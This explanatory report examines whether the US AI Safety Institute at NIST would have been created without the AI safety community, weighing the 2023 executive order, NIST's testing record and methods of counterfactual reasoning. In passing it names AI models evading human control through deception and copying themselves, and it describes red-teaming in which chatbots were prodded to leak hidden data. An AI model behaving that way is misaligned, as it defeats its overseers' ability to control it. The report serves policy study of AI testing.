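# Would the United States have created its AI Safety Institute without the AI safety community?

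## What the institute was and how it was announced

The US AI Safety Institute was a small federal office for evaluating the most capable AI models and writing guidance on how to test them. The Commerce Department announced it on 1 November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The office still exists, under its third name. Researchers and advocates who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe had wanted governments to test AI models, and some of them later worked at the institute. But it may not have needed them to be created, because by late 2023 officials in Washington had their own reasons to want such a body, and Britain was already building one.

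### NIST, frontier models and dangerous capabilities

NIST was founded in 1901 and keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks. In *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), The National credits it with American standards for data encryption, mobile networks and the internet. A standard here is an agreed specification or test method. Companies mostly adopt NIST's standards because customers, other firms or regulators expect them to.

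NIST does not regulate, so it cannot license an AI model, fine its developer or order anyone to hand a model over for inspection. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), compared the government's treatment of AI with its treatment of cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes safety standards. NIST can run similar tests on an AI model if a company provides access, but prescribing standards is left to others.

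A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, as GPT-4 was in 2023. The term is awkward to write into law because the models it covers change as AI improves. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used a related, more formal term, "dual-use foundation model". *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

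The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things like these. Testers might give it a program with a known security hole and see whether it can break in, or have biologists grade its advice on a difficult laboratory procedure. Many models refuse such requests from ordinary users, so testers also try to get around the refusals, which is called red-teaming. Under the order's definition, a model is dual-use even if its maker releases it with safeguards, since someone may remove them.

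In pre-deployment testing, outsiders run these tests before a model's public release. They need the developer's cooperation, because nobody else has the model yet.

### From the order to the call for members

Biden signed the order on 30 October. On 1 November, Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute, announced that the United States would create its own at NIST, and promised a formal partnership between the two. Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters that the American institute would evaluate known and emerging risks of frontier models, and quoted Raimondo saying that the private sector "must step up".

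Vice President Kamala Harris made the same announcement that day from the US Embassy in London. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* places her speech at Bletchley Park, but in the transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she tells her embassy audience that she will join the summit the next day. On Thursday 2 November, NIST called for organisations to join a consortium that would support the institute.

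Harris said that she and Biden "have established" the institute, while Raimondo used the future tense. Raimondo's wording was more accurate, since neither of them named a director, a budget or a number of staff. The confusion persisted months later, when Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as director. NIST's bulletin announcing the choice, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, described the institute's founding as a future event in its first sentence and a past one in its third.

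The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) of 1 November gives the fullest list of the institute's tasks. The institute would create guidelines, tools and benchmarks for evaluating and reducing dangerous capabilities, putting into practice the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST published in January 2023. It would also conduct its own evaluations, including red-teaming. It would write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy, and exchange information with foreign counterparts. The Department of Commerce (2023) emphasized "evaluating the most advanced AI models" and added that the institute would provide testing environments for outside researchers.

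Harris meant the remit to be broad, though the office's name suggests a narrow one. She acknowledged in her speech that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then argued that a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly man off his health plan is existential for him, and that AI safety has to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". The announcement included work on discrimination and watermarking as well as dangerous capabilities, so it is hard to read as only a victory for people worried about catastrophe or only ordinary consumer protection.

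The consortium mostly resembled NIST's ordinary work. NIST (2023) asked members to contribute expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure or meeting space, and to sign a cooperative research agreement, the usual contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and outsiders. Letters of interest were due by 2 December. NIST listed fields of expertise including measurement science, human-AI teaming, explainability and economic analysis. The list, which NIST presented as a sample, did not include biosecurity or cybersecurity. However, the formal notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), singled out the most capable models as a focus.

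The consortium launched in early 2024 with about 200 member organisations and later grew to more than 280, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. Its membership is decent evidence of how widely industry and universities were willing to sign up, but not a good guide to the institute's testing of models.

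### What the 2023 order says about NIST

Contrary to a common account, Biden's executive order did not create the institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a December press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, describes the institute as "established in" the order. But the words "AI Safety Institute" do not appear anywhere in the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The closest passage is a statement of principle in section 2, where Biden wrote that safe AI requires evaluations as well as "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" to test systems before use.

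Reluctance to create new bodies does not explain the omission, because Biden created several in the same order. He set up a White House AI Council, an AI Safety and Security Board to advise the Department of Homeland Security, a task force at the Department of Health and Human Services and another on hiring AI specialists. He also told the Department of Energy to open an office to coordinate its AI work.

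NIST got tasks instead. Section 4.1 gave it 270 days, until late July 2024, to do three things that bear on evaluation:

- start an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- write guidelines that would enable developers, especially developers of dual-use foundation models, to red-team their own systems;
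- help to make testing environments available, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

In all of these, NIST was to equip others to do the testing. Biden gave the more hands-on work to the Department of Energy, which was to build tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. Under section 4.2, the Commerce Department was to require developers to report their own red-team results to the government. Until the department set better criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred million billion billion), with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

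The fact sheet of 1 November went further than the order of 30 October. The order told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, while the fact sheet said NIST's new institute would also do some red-teaming itself. This difference deserves only limited weight, because a fact sheet is a summary for the press and officials may have drafted both documents in the same weeks. But testing by the government itself set the institute apart from NIST's earlier AI work, and Biden had not ordered NIST to do it. Where the idea of government testing came from is therefore a large part of the question this report addresses.

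### A departmental decision

Raimondo said that the institute would "fulfill priorities of the Executive Order", and NIST called it part of the agency's response to the order. The Commerce Department headed its press release "At the Direction of President Biden", so the White House may well have asked for the institute, and it certainly approved. Formally, though, the president gave the department a set of tasks, and the department decided to create an office to carry them out.

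An institute's legal form determines who can undo it. A department can open an office with the powers and money it already has, and a later secretary can rename, merge or close that office just as easily. A body created by executive order is vulnerable if a later president withdraws the order. A body that Congress has written into law (an authorization) lasts until Congress changes the law, although it still needs money from Congress each year (an appropriation) to do much.

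President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). In another order, published on 31 January, he told his advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). Because Biden's order had not created the institute, revoking it did not remove the institute's founding document. The institute lost the presidential tasks it had been built around but remained part of the Commerce Department, and the new administration had to decide what to do with it.

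Commerce could open the institute by departmental decision, which required the agreement of a fairly small number of officials and no vote in Congress. The legal record is therefore consistent with two explanations. A small group of outsiders with good arguments and good contacts could plausibly have swayed the decision. But it was also easy enough that Commerce might have made it for quite modest reasons, such as having something to announce at a summit.

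The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023). By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used that day in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. NIST also dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name on 29 May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

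### The AI safety community, and the question

In this report, the AI safety community means the researchers, advocates, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Its boundaries are unclear, but outsiders recognised it as a group. According to a press release from Foushee's office, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST to warn that findings within the AI safety research community were "often self-referential" and that its members disagreed about the scope and definitions of their field.

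The definition leaves out many people who care about making AI safe in a wider sense. On the day Harris announced the institute, she also announced that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, had committed more than $200 million to AI work on democracy and rights, workers, transparency and similar causes. Those foundations were influential, but they did not focus on catastrophe. A defence official who worries about bioweapons does not count as part of the community for that reason alone, because governments worried about bioweapons long before language models existed.

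Anthropic is hard to classify as either part of the AI safety community or part of the industry. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 with the safety of advanced AI as its stated purpose, and it shares much of its outlook and many of its people with the community. It also builds and sells frontier models, so it is one of the firms the institute was meant to test and has a commercial interest in how that testing works. If Anthropic lobbies for government evaluations, its classification determines whether that is evidence that the community supplied the push or that the push would have come from companies anyway. Neither label is obviously wrong, so it is best to count Anthropic separately wherever the choice would change the answer.

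Whether the United States would have created the institute without this community is really four questions, about existence, timing, design and competence, and their answers may differ. The first is whether any federal body would have taken on the testing of frontier models. The second is when, since an office that opened in 2026, after an alarming incident, would be a different achievement from one announced in 2023. The third is whether the office would have had the design described in the announcement, which placed it in a standards agency, relied on voluntary cooperation, and listed dangerous capabilities alongside watermarking and discrimination. The fourth is whether the office could have found people able to test a frontier model well enough for its developer to take the results seriously, which an office with the same name and founding date might have failed to do.

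## How to judge whether it would have existed anyway

All four questions are about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one cause had been absent and everything else had been as similar as possible. We can't rerun 2023 without the safety community to find out. Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists face the same problem whenever they explain a single event, and their methods apply fairly well here.

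### The but-for test

Lawyers in the English-speaking world usually begin with the but-for test. They ask whether the harm would still have happened without the defendant's act. If it would, the act did not cause the harm. Here, the test is whether the institute would still have opened without the AI safety community.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* uses the case of a sailor who drowns after someone has destroyed his tugboat's life preserver to illustrate two difficulties in judging what would have happened otherwise. First, it is hard to prove that the life preserver would have saved him, because a crewmate might not have thrown it in time. Second, it is unclear what to imagine in place of the destruction. The boat might have had a sound life preserver, or one that heavy seas had already wrecked.

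This vagueness is a serious problem for the institute, because removing the safety community from its beginnings would probably also remove Anthropic and some of the vocabulary that officials now use for dangerous capabilities. The resulting world is so unfamiliar that it is hard to say anything about it. A smaller change is to keep history as it was until early 2023, and then imagine that nobody whose main worry was catastrophe advised, lobbied or worked for a government. This resembles the approach of the philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis held the past fixed until about the time the cause would have occurred.

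The smaller change is the better choice because documents from 2023 provide direct evidence about it. But it leaves out any influence the community had through ideas officials had absorbed earlier, so it will tend to understate the community's role.

### When several causes were each enough

Suppose two people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either one alone would have destroyed. By the but-for test, neither fire caused the damage, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. Judges have found this result absurd. Philosophers call such a case overdetermination. The test gives the same result if one fire burns the house down and the other arrives a few minutes later, although most people would then blame only the first fire.

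The institute may be a similar case. If officials in Washington were about to create it, and Britain's example would also have been enough, removing either cause would change nothing, but removing both might leave no institute. The but-for test still correctly answers whether the institute would have existed without a particular group. It misleads when people take "it would have existed anyway" to mean "the group had nothing to do with it", or when they remove causes only one at a time.

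Courts and legal theorists have modified the test in several ways, and three of these are useful here:

- A factor can count as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result, even if another sufficient set was also present.
- The result can be described more finely. Instead of asking whether any testing body would have existed, ask whether this one would have, in November 2023, at NIST, with these tasks. But with a fine enough description, almost everything becomes a cause of everything else.
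- A cause has to make its effect happen sooner. This is a good reason to measure delay as well as existence.

If advocates only changed the date the institute opened, it is clearer to say that they caused it to open early than that they caused it to exist. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a similar case, in which rain in December postpones a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire.

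Dividing credit among contributors is a separate problem. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that if each contributor gets credit for whatever would not have happened without them, the credits need not add up to the total. Newton and Leibniz each get zero credit for calculus, because each would have invented it without the other. If two donors are both essential to a project worth 15 units, each gets credit for all 15. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

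As an invented example, suppose that Washington's own plans were enough to produce the institute, and that Britain and safety researchers were also enough together, but not separately. With all three present, removing any one changes nothing, so each gets zero but-for credit. Each one's Shapley share is the fraction of the six possible joining orders in which its arrival makes the group sufficient. That happens for Washington in four orders, for Britain in one and for the researchers in one, so their shares are two thirds, one sixth and one sixth.

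These shares depend on how we count the participants. If we count Washington as three separate actors who all had to agree, say Commerce, NIST and the White House, the researchers' share rises from one sixth to three tenths, although the events are the same. Sempere found a similar effect in a vaccination example after splitting a government into ten organisations. Shapley values are a good reminder that someone can contribute to an outcome that would have happened without them, but the values are too arbitrary to measure the community's influence on the institute.

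### Credit along a chain

If safety researchers shaped the British body, and Britain prompted the American one, then the researchers share credit for the American one even though Britain was the more immediate cause. Lewis defined causation by such chains, in which each event depends on the one before. Historians reason the same way when they trace a war back through several earlier events.

However, one event can cause a second, and the second can cause a third, without the first causing the third. In an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire and turns the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame and the purple flame caused the ignition, but it seems wrong to say that the salts caused the ignition, since a yellow flame would also have ignited the object.

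The safety researchers could be in Jones's position. Perhaps they gave the British body its focus on catastrophic risks, while American officials responded only to its existence. The researchers would then deserve credit for Britain's focus but not, by this route, for the existence of the American institute. Crediting them with the American institute through the British body requires showing that American officials responded to the feature of that body that the researchers caused.

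Uncertainty also accumulates with each step in the argument. For illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance that Britain would not have acted without the researchers, and a 50% chance that the United States would not have acted without Britain. If these are independent, the chance that both are true is 25%. The researchers may also have influenced Washington directly, but that claim would need its own evidence.

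### What evidence would distinguish the three accounts

Political scientists who study a single case often use process tracing, which means checking specific evidence against what each explanation predicts about how events unfolded. Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts predictions by whether they are certain and whether they are unique. A prediction is certain if the explanation cannot be true when the prediction is false, and unique if no other plausible explanation makes it.

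A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the state on the day of the murder. If he was elsewhere, he is innocent, but many innocent people were in the state too. A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect holding a smoking gun is probably guilty, but one without a gun may still be guilty. A straw-in-the-wind test uses a prediction that is neither certain nor unique, so the result makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. Evidence that is both certain and unique, such as film from a bank's security camera, could settle the matter either way, but it is rare.

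The table gives one possible finding of each kind for the three accounts of the institute's origin.

| Account | Must be true (hoop test) | Would nearly prove it (smoking gun) | Slight support (straw in the wind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington was already heading there | Officials had their own reasons to want government testing of AI models | A planning memo for a testing office that predates Britain's announcement and owes nothing to safety advocates | NIST had already published guidance on AI risk |
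| The United States followed Britain | American officials knew of Britain's plans before settling their own | An internal message proposing the institute because Britain was about to announce one | Raimondo announced the institute at a British summit |
| The safety community supplied the idea and the push | The community's proposals had reached the officials who decided, directly or through others | An email from before the decision in which an official credits a safety group with the idea and says nobody in government had considered it | Safety advocates had publicly called for government testing |

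Even if the planning memo was dated before Britain's public announcement, that would not show that the American plan was independent of Britain's, because British officials might already have described their plans in private. And if the memo predated all British contact, its author could still have got the idea from the safety community, so we would need to know where the idea came from. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) illustrates how much such details matter with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead horse trainer is found with a surgical knife. An extraordinarily unusual knife would nearly prove that he meant to harm the horse, while a somewhat odd one would be only weak evidence, or a "straw in the wind".

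If no such memo turns up in the public record, that is weak evidence that none was written, because departments do not publish most of their internal paperwork. Its absence from a complete release of the files would be much stronger evidence, since Commerce would normally produce paperwork when planning an office. Van Evera discusses a similar dispute about the Spanish-American War of 1898. Some historians argue that American leaders conspired to start the war in order to seize the Philippines, yet the leaders' diaries, letters and official archives contain no mention of a plot. Critics find this absence decisive, while believers reply that good conspirators leave no records. That reply does not apply to Commerce, because planning an office is not a conspiracy.

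More than one account can also be true. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier cites work by the political scientist Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that do not exclude one another. Evidence that Britain affected the date is hardly evidence that safety researchers did not affect the design.

Weak clues can add up. As an invented example, suppose an account has a 50% chance of being true, and each of four clues is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the account is true as if it is false. One clue raises the probability to 60%, and four independent clues raise it to about 84%. If all four come from one advocate's recollections, they raise it little more than one clue would.

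### Who has reason to exaggerate

Participants are the obvious witnesses, but most of them have something to gain from how the story is told. Advocates want to show donors and colleagues that they achieved something. Lyons, McKay and Reifler investigated whether American lobbyists exaggerate their own success, reasoning that overconfidence makes people look competent and so raises their standing. Anyone who might claim to have helped create a federal institute has the same incentive to exaggerate.

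Critics of the safety community are also biased toward overstating its influence, because an institute captured by a small movement is easier to attack than one that officials wanted for ordinary reasons. So when an advocate and a critic agree that the community was very influential, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is.

Officials, by contrast, have reason to understate outside influence. They generally want a decision to look like their own judgement about the public interest, and crediting outside advocates invites accusations of capture. Testimony therefore deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's interest, as when an advocate says the institute was coming anyway or an official says a safety researcher changed her mind. Documents from before the decision are better evidence still, because the people who wrote them had less reason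 to compete for credit.

Dür's *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* compares process tracing with two other methods: asking people who was influential, and checking how closely the outcome matched what a group wanted. Dür recommends using several methods together because all of them have shortcomings. Asking people brings in the biases above. Checking the outcome may not show who influenced it in this case, because the community, some officials and the British government may all have wanted much the same thing.

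### From probabilities to months

After weighing the evidence, someone can express their conclusion as an expected delay, which is the sum of each possible delay multiplied by its probability. The probabilities below are all invented to show the method. June 2026 represents a late start because President Trump signed an order that month on voluntary government assessment of frontier models.

| Without the safety community | Delay counted to December 2026 | Chance, first version | Chance, second version |
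|---|---|---|---|
| Same start date, November 2023 | 0 months | 40% | 80% |
| Start in June 2026 | 31 months | 40% | 10% |
| No start by December 2026 | 37 months | 20% | 10% |

In the first version the expected delay is 0.4 × 31 + 0.2 × 37 = 19.8 months. In the second it is 0.1 × 31 + 0.1 × 37 = 6.8 months, about a third as long. Almost all of the difference comes from the chance that the institute would have started on the same date anyway, so two people who agree about nearly everything else can reach very different conclusions if they read the evidence on that point differently.

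The average of 19.8 months also hides the fact that the possible outcomes are either no delay or a delay of more than two and a half years. "Never" counts as 37 months only because the calculation stops in December 2026. If it ran to December 2030 and an office that had not opened by 2026 still did not exist, "never" would count as 85 months, and the two answers would rise to 29.4 and 11.6.

Months are also a poor measure of value, because an office may accomplish far more in some months than in others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an office spends its first 12 months hiring and then does one unit of useful testing a month. An office that opened in November 2023 would have done 25 units by December 2026, and one that opened in June 2026 would have done none. With the first version's probabilities, the expected loss without the safety community is 60% of 25, or 15 units.

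Now suppose that an office with the same start date but without staff from the safety community would have done only half as much. That adds 0.4 × 12.5 = 5 units of loss, all from the case with no delay, for a total of 20. But an office that opened in 2026 might have had more money and could have borrowed methods that others had already developed. If it did three units a month from the start, it would have done 18 by December, and the total expected loss would fall to 12.8 units. The expected delay is 19.8 months throughout.

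## The view that Washington was already heading there

The best argument that the institute would have opened at about the same time without the safety community starts with NIST's history. By 2023 NIST had been testing commercial algorithms for decades, Congress had given it a mission in AI, and President Biden was drafting an executive order on AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an office for testing AI models could have seemed an obvious next step even to officials who had never met a safety researcher.

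### Congress gives NIST a mission in AI

NIST's main legal responsibilities for AI come from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced it with Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican. The bill, *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, and for other purposes*, lists cosponsors from both parties. Congress later added it to the annual defence act, which it passed over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, according to *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. Trump had objected to other parts of the defence act. The bill's sponsors mostly talked about research and American leadership in AI, not catastrophe.

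The provisions on NIST, in the US Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), gave the agency two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. They also allowed it to support work on benchmarks for "safety assurance", study whether AI systems can withstand attacks, and sign cooperative research agreements with companies. Congress authorized $64 million for this work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but it had to appropriate the money separately.

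In August 2022 Congress added to these powers in the CHIPS and Science Act, a law mainly about semiconductors and research. The relevant part, the *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act* (2022, copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws), allows NIST to set up AI testbeds, which could examine the conditions that lead AI systems to fail, malfunction or come under attack.

So NIST needed no new legal powers to start testing AI models in 2023. But Congress had mostly written that NIST "may" do these things, and an agency can leave such a power unused for years. In the same 2022 law, Congress used the firmer "shall" when it told NIST to run a test programme for companies that sell biometric technology, such as face and fingerprint recognition, and it listed what the tests should cover. It gave no such order for general-purpose AI models.

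In the 2020 Act, Congress allowed NIST to support "one or more institutes" working on measurement and standards for trustworthy AI. These are research institutes, usually at universities, that federal agencies fund through grants. The provision was therefore not the origin of the AI Safety Institute, which is a testing office inside NIST.

### The risk framework of January 2023

NIST roughly met the two-year deadline, publishing the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) quoted NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, saying it would help organisations that had committed to AI principles "convert those principles into practice".

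The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent cases to the front of the queue.

- **Govern:** The hospital decides who is responsible for the software, who can switch it off, and how staff should report problems. This applies throughout the rest of the process.
- **Map:** It works out how doctors will use the software and what could go wrong. It might learn that the developer trained the software on adults, while a fifth of its own patients are children.
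- **Measure:** It runs the software on old X-rays for which it already knows the diagnosis, and counts how many urgent cases the software misses among adults and among children.
- **Manage:** It decides what to do about the results. It might use the software only for adults, check the error rate every month, and stop if the rate rises above a limit.

NIST never sees the X-rays or the software, and the hospital sets its own limit for acceptable errors. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) says that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation should accept. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that the suggested actions are not a checklist.

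An AI company could apply the same four functions to a frontier model that might help someone make a pathogen, but it would have trouble with the third, measurement. The hospital has old X-rays with known diagnoses, but in January 2023 nobody had an accepted way to measure how much a chatbot helps a would-be bioterrorist. NIST acknowledged a general version of this problem, a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. It also warned that developers can game measurements and that laboratory results may not match what happens in the real world.

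The framework is therefore decent evidence that NIST was the natural agency for federal work on AI risk, and Raimondo would have had trouble justifying the choice of another. It is much weaker evidence on whether NIST would have tested models itself.

### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST's record with face recognition is stronger evidence. NIST began evaluating fingerprint systems in the 1960s, and it has tested face recognition algorithms since 2000. AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, traces the face tests to a Defense Department counterdrug effort that needed to evaluate prototypes the government had paid for.

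Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification*, set out the rules for software that judges whether two photos show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explained the order of work. Together they describe a test that goes roughly like this:

1. The developer signs an agreement and sends NIST its algorithm as compiled code, which NIST can run but cannot easily read. Taking part is free and open to any organisation in the world.
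2. NIST runs the algorithm on a few sample images and checks that the output is identical to what the developer got on its own computers.
3. NIST times the algorithm. Under the 2017 rules, it had about a second to process a typical photo and five milliseconds to compare two faces.
4. NIST runs the algorithm on large collections of photos that the developer has never seen. It counts false positives, where the software matches two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photos of the same person.
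5. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name, next to everyone else's.

NIST also guards against cheating. By 2019 it let each developer submit only one algorithm every four months, partly to stop developers from repeatedly adjusting their software to the hidden photos. If NIST caught an algorithm trying to contact an outside server, it would stop all tests for the organisation that submitted it and delete that organisation's reports.

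NIST's facial recognition tests were large, and it published results that the industry would not have welcomed. In January 2020 Chuck Romine, who ran NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* that NIST had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images to study differences between demographic groups. It found that false positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100 between groups.

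Developers nevertheless asked for more frequent tests, which NIST used to run every two to four years, and in 2017 NIST began accepting algorithms at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). The developers had a commercial reason, because many public and private buyers expect or require a NIST evaluation before they sign a contract, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

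Romine also told Congress that the algorithms were prototypes and not necessarily available as products. NIST had spent years testing companies' unreleased AI, with their consent, on secret test data. This testing, which the safety community had no part in starting, looks on the surface a lot like pre-deployment testing of frontier models.

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities resembles NIST's face recognition testing less than it first appears. NIST can score face recognition because it knows who is in each photo. Testers have no similar answer key for whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, so they have to invent tasks, find experts to grade the answers, and decide how much help is dangerous.

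Access would also be harder. A face recognition company can give NIST a compiled file to run on NIST's own machines. A frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are its developer's most valuable secret, and running the model takes far more computing power than the machines in NIST's face tests have. A tester would more likely send questions to the model on the company's own servers, an arrangement that NIST's face recognition rules prohibit.

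AI companies also gain less from the results than face recognition vendors do. A good accuracy score helps sell face recognition software, but customers do not choose an AI model for its score on a bioweapons test. An AI company might still want the government's reassurance that its safeguards work, or hope that cooperation would head off regulation. But NIST could not assume that AI developers would volunteer as readily as face recognition vendors had.

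### The generative AI working group

On 22 June 2023, about five months after publishing the framework, NIST started a public working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. NIST wanted volunteers to help adapt the framework to these systems first, and then to support its work on testing and measurement. In the longer term, the volunteers would look for ways to use generative AI on problems such as health and climate change.

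About 1,000 people joined. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's AI programme, told Congress in October 2023 that they were helping to write four sets of guidelines, on checking generative models before deployment, the origin of digital content, the disclosure of incidents, and governance (*Balancing Knowledge and Governance*).

So NIST was considering pre-release tests several months before the institute existed. But it planned only to write guidelines for them, and a group of 1,000 volunteers could not have examined a secret model. The company would have tested its own model or hired someone else to, as the hospital does with its X-ray software.

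NIST's plans were also less independent than they first appear, because of its contacts that summer. In the same announcement, NIST promoted a video interview in which Tabassi questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The interview doesn't show that Clark influenced NIST's plans, but anything NIST planned after June 2023 came from people who had already heard from a company with close ties to the safety community. The 2020 Act, the framework and the face recognition tests are better evidence for this view, because they would all exist even if the community had stopped engaging with governments in early 2023.

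### Other routes open in 2023

Federal testing could also have started outside NIST. At least five other efforts were under way that year, each with different backers.

The White House negotiated the closest precedent for pre-deployment testing, a set of voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have their AI systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments apply only to models more powerful than any then available, according to the full text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). The companies promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical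 systems, bias, and whether a model could copy itself.

This is close to the list of dangers the institute would later examine, but no government agency is mentioned as a tester. Each company would choose its own experts. The companies mentioned NIST's framework only as an example of shared standards they might adopt.

Biden's officials intended to go further. In September, when eight more companies joined, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this first step had to lead to binding regulation. Once companies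 had accepted outside testing in principle, the government could fairly easily offer to do some of it. Apart from the face recognition tests, the commitments are probably the best evidence for the view that Washington was already heading towards an institute.

But it does not show that Washington was acting without the safety community's influence. One item concerned AI models copying themselves, a risk that worried safety researchers but generally not standards officials or consumer advocates. Its inclusion suggests that the researchers' ideas had reached the negotiations by July, perhaps through the companies. The biological and cyber items are weaker evidence of this, since national security officials had long worried about both.

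The public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, had quite different origins. The conference's AI Village organised it in August 2023 with two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. The White House backed it, eight AI developers supplied models, and NIST had already said that its working group would support the agency's participation. More than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots misbehave, for example by revealing a hidden credit card number or stating falsehoods. The companies showed that they would let strangers attack their models under government sponsorship. However, an open event is a poor place to test a secret model or to check whether a model will give instructions for making a weapon, and the organisers did not design it as a check before release.

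The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, took a third approach. On 28 September 2023 its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center to protect American AI from foreign spies and hackers and to help the military and its contractors adopt AI safely. The center planned to develop methods for evaluating AI security, so it could have grown into a body that tested frontier models, and the NSA did gain a role in assessing them in 2026. But in 2023 Nakasone was mostly concerned with attacks on AI systems, and an agency can become very good at preventing foreign governments from stealing a model without testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

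The Energy Department was better placed to ask that question, at least about nuclear weapons. Its laboratories design them, and only people with access to classified information can fully judge whether a chatbot's answer about them is dangerous. In his 2023 executive order, Biden gave the department its evaluation tasks and told it to consult private AI laboratories, but he did not require those laboratories to hand over their unreleased models. Still, the department had the expertise, secure buildings and an obvious reason to care. If NIST had never opened its institute, the department would have been a likely place for some testing to begin, probably in secret and on a narrower set of dangers.

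In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, outlined a law that would have given the most powerful body of all, an independent agency, the job of licensing companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose AI. Unlike NIST, the agency could have refused permission. To get a license, a company would have needed a programme for testing its models before deployment, and the agency could have audited the company.

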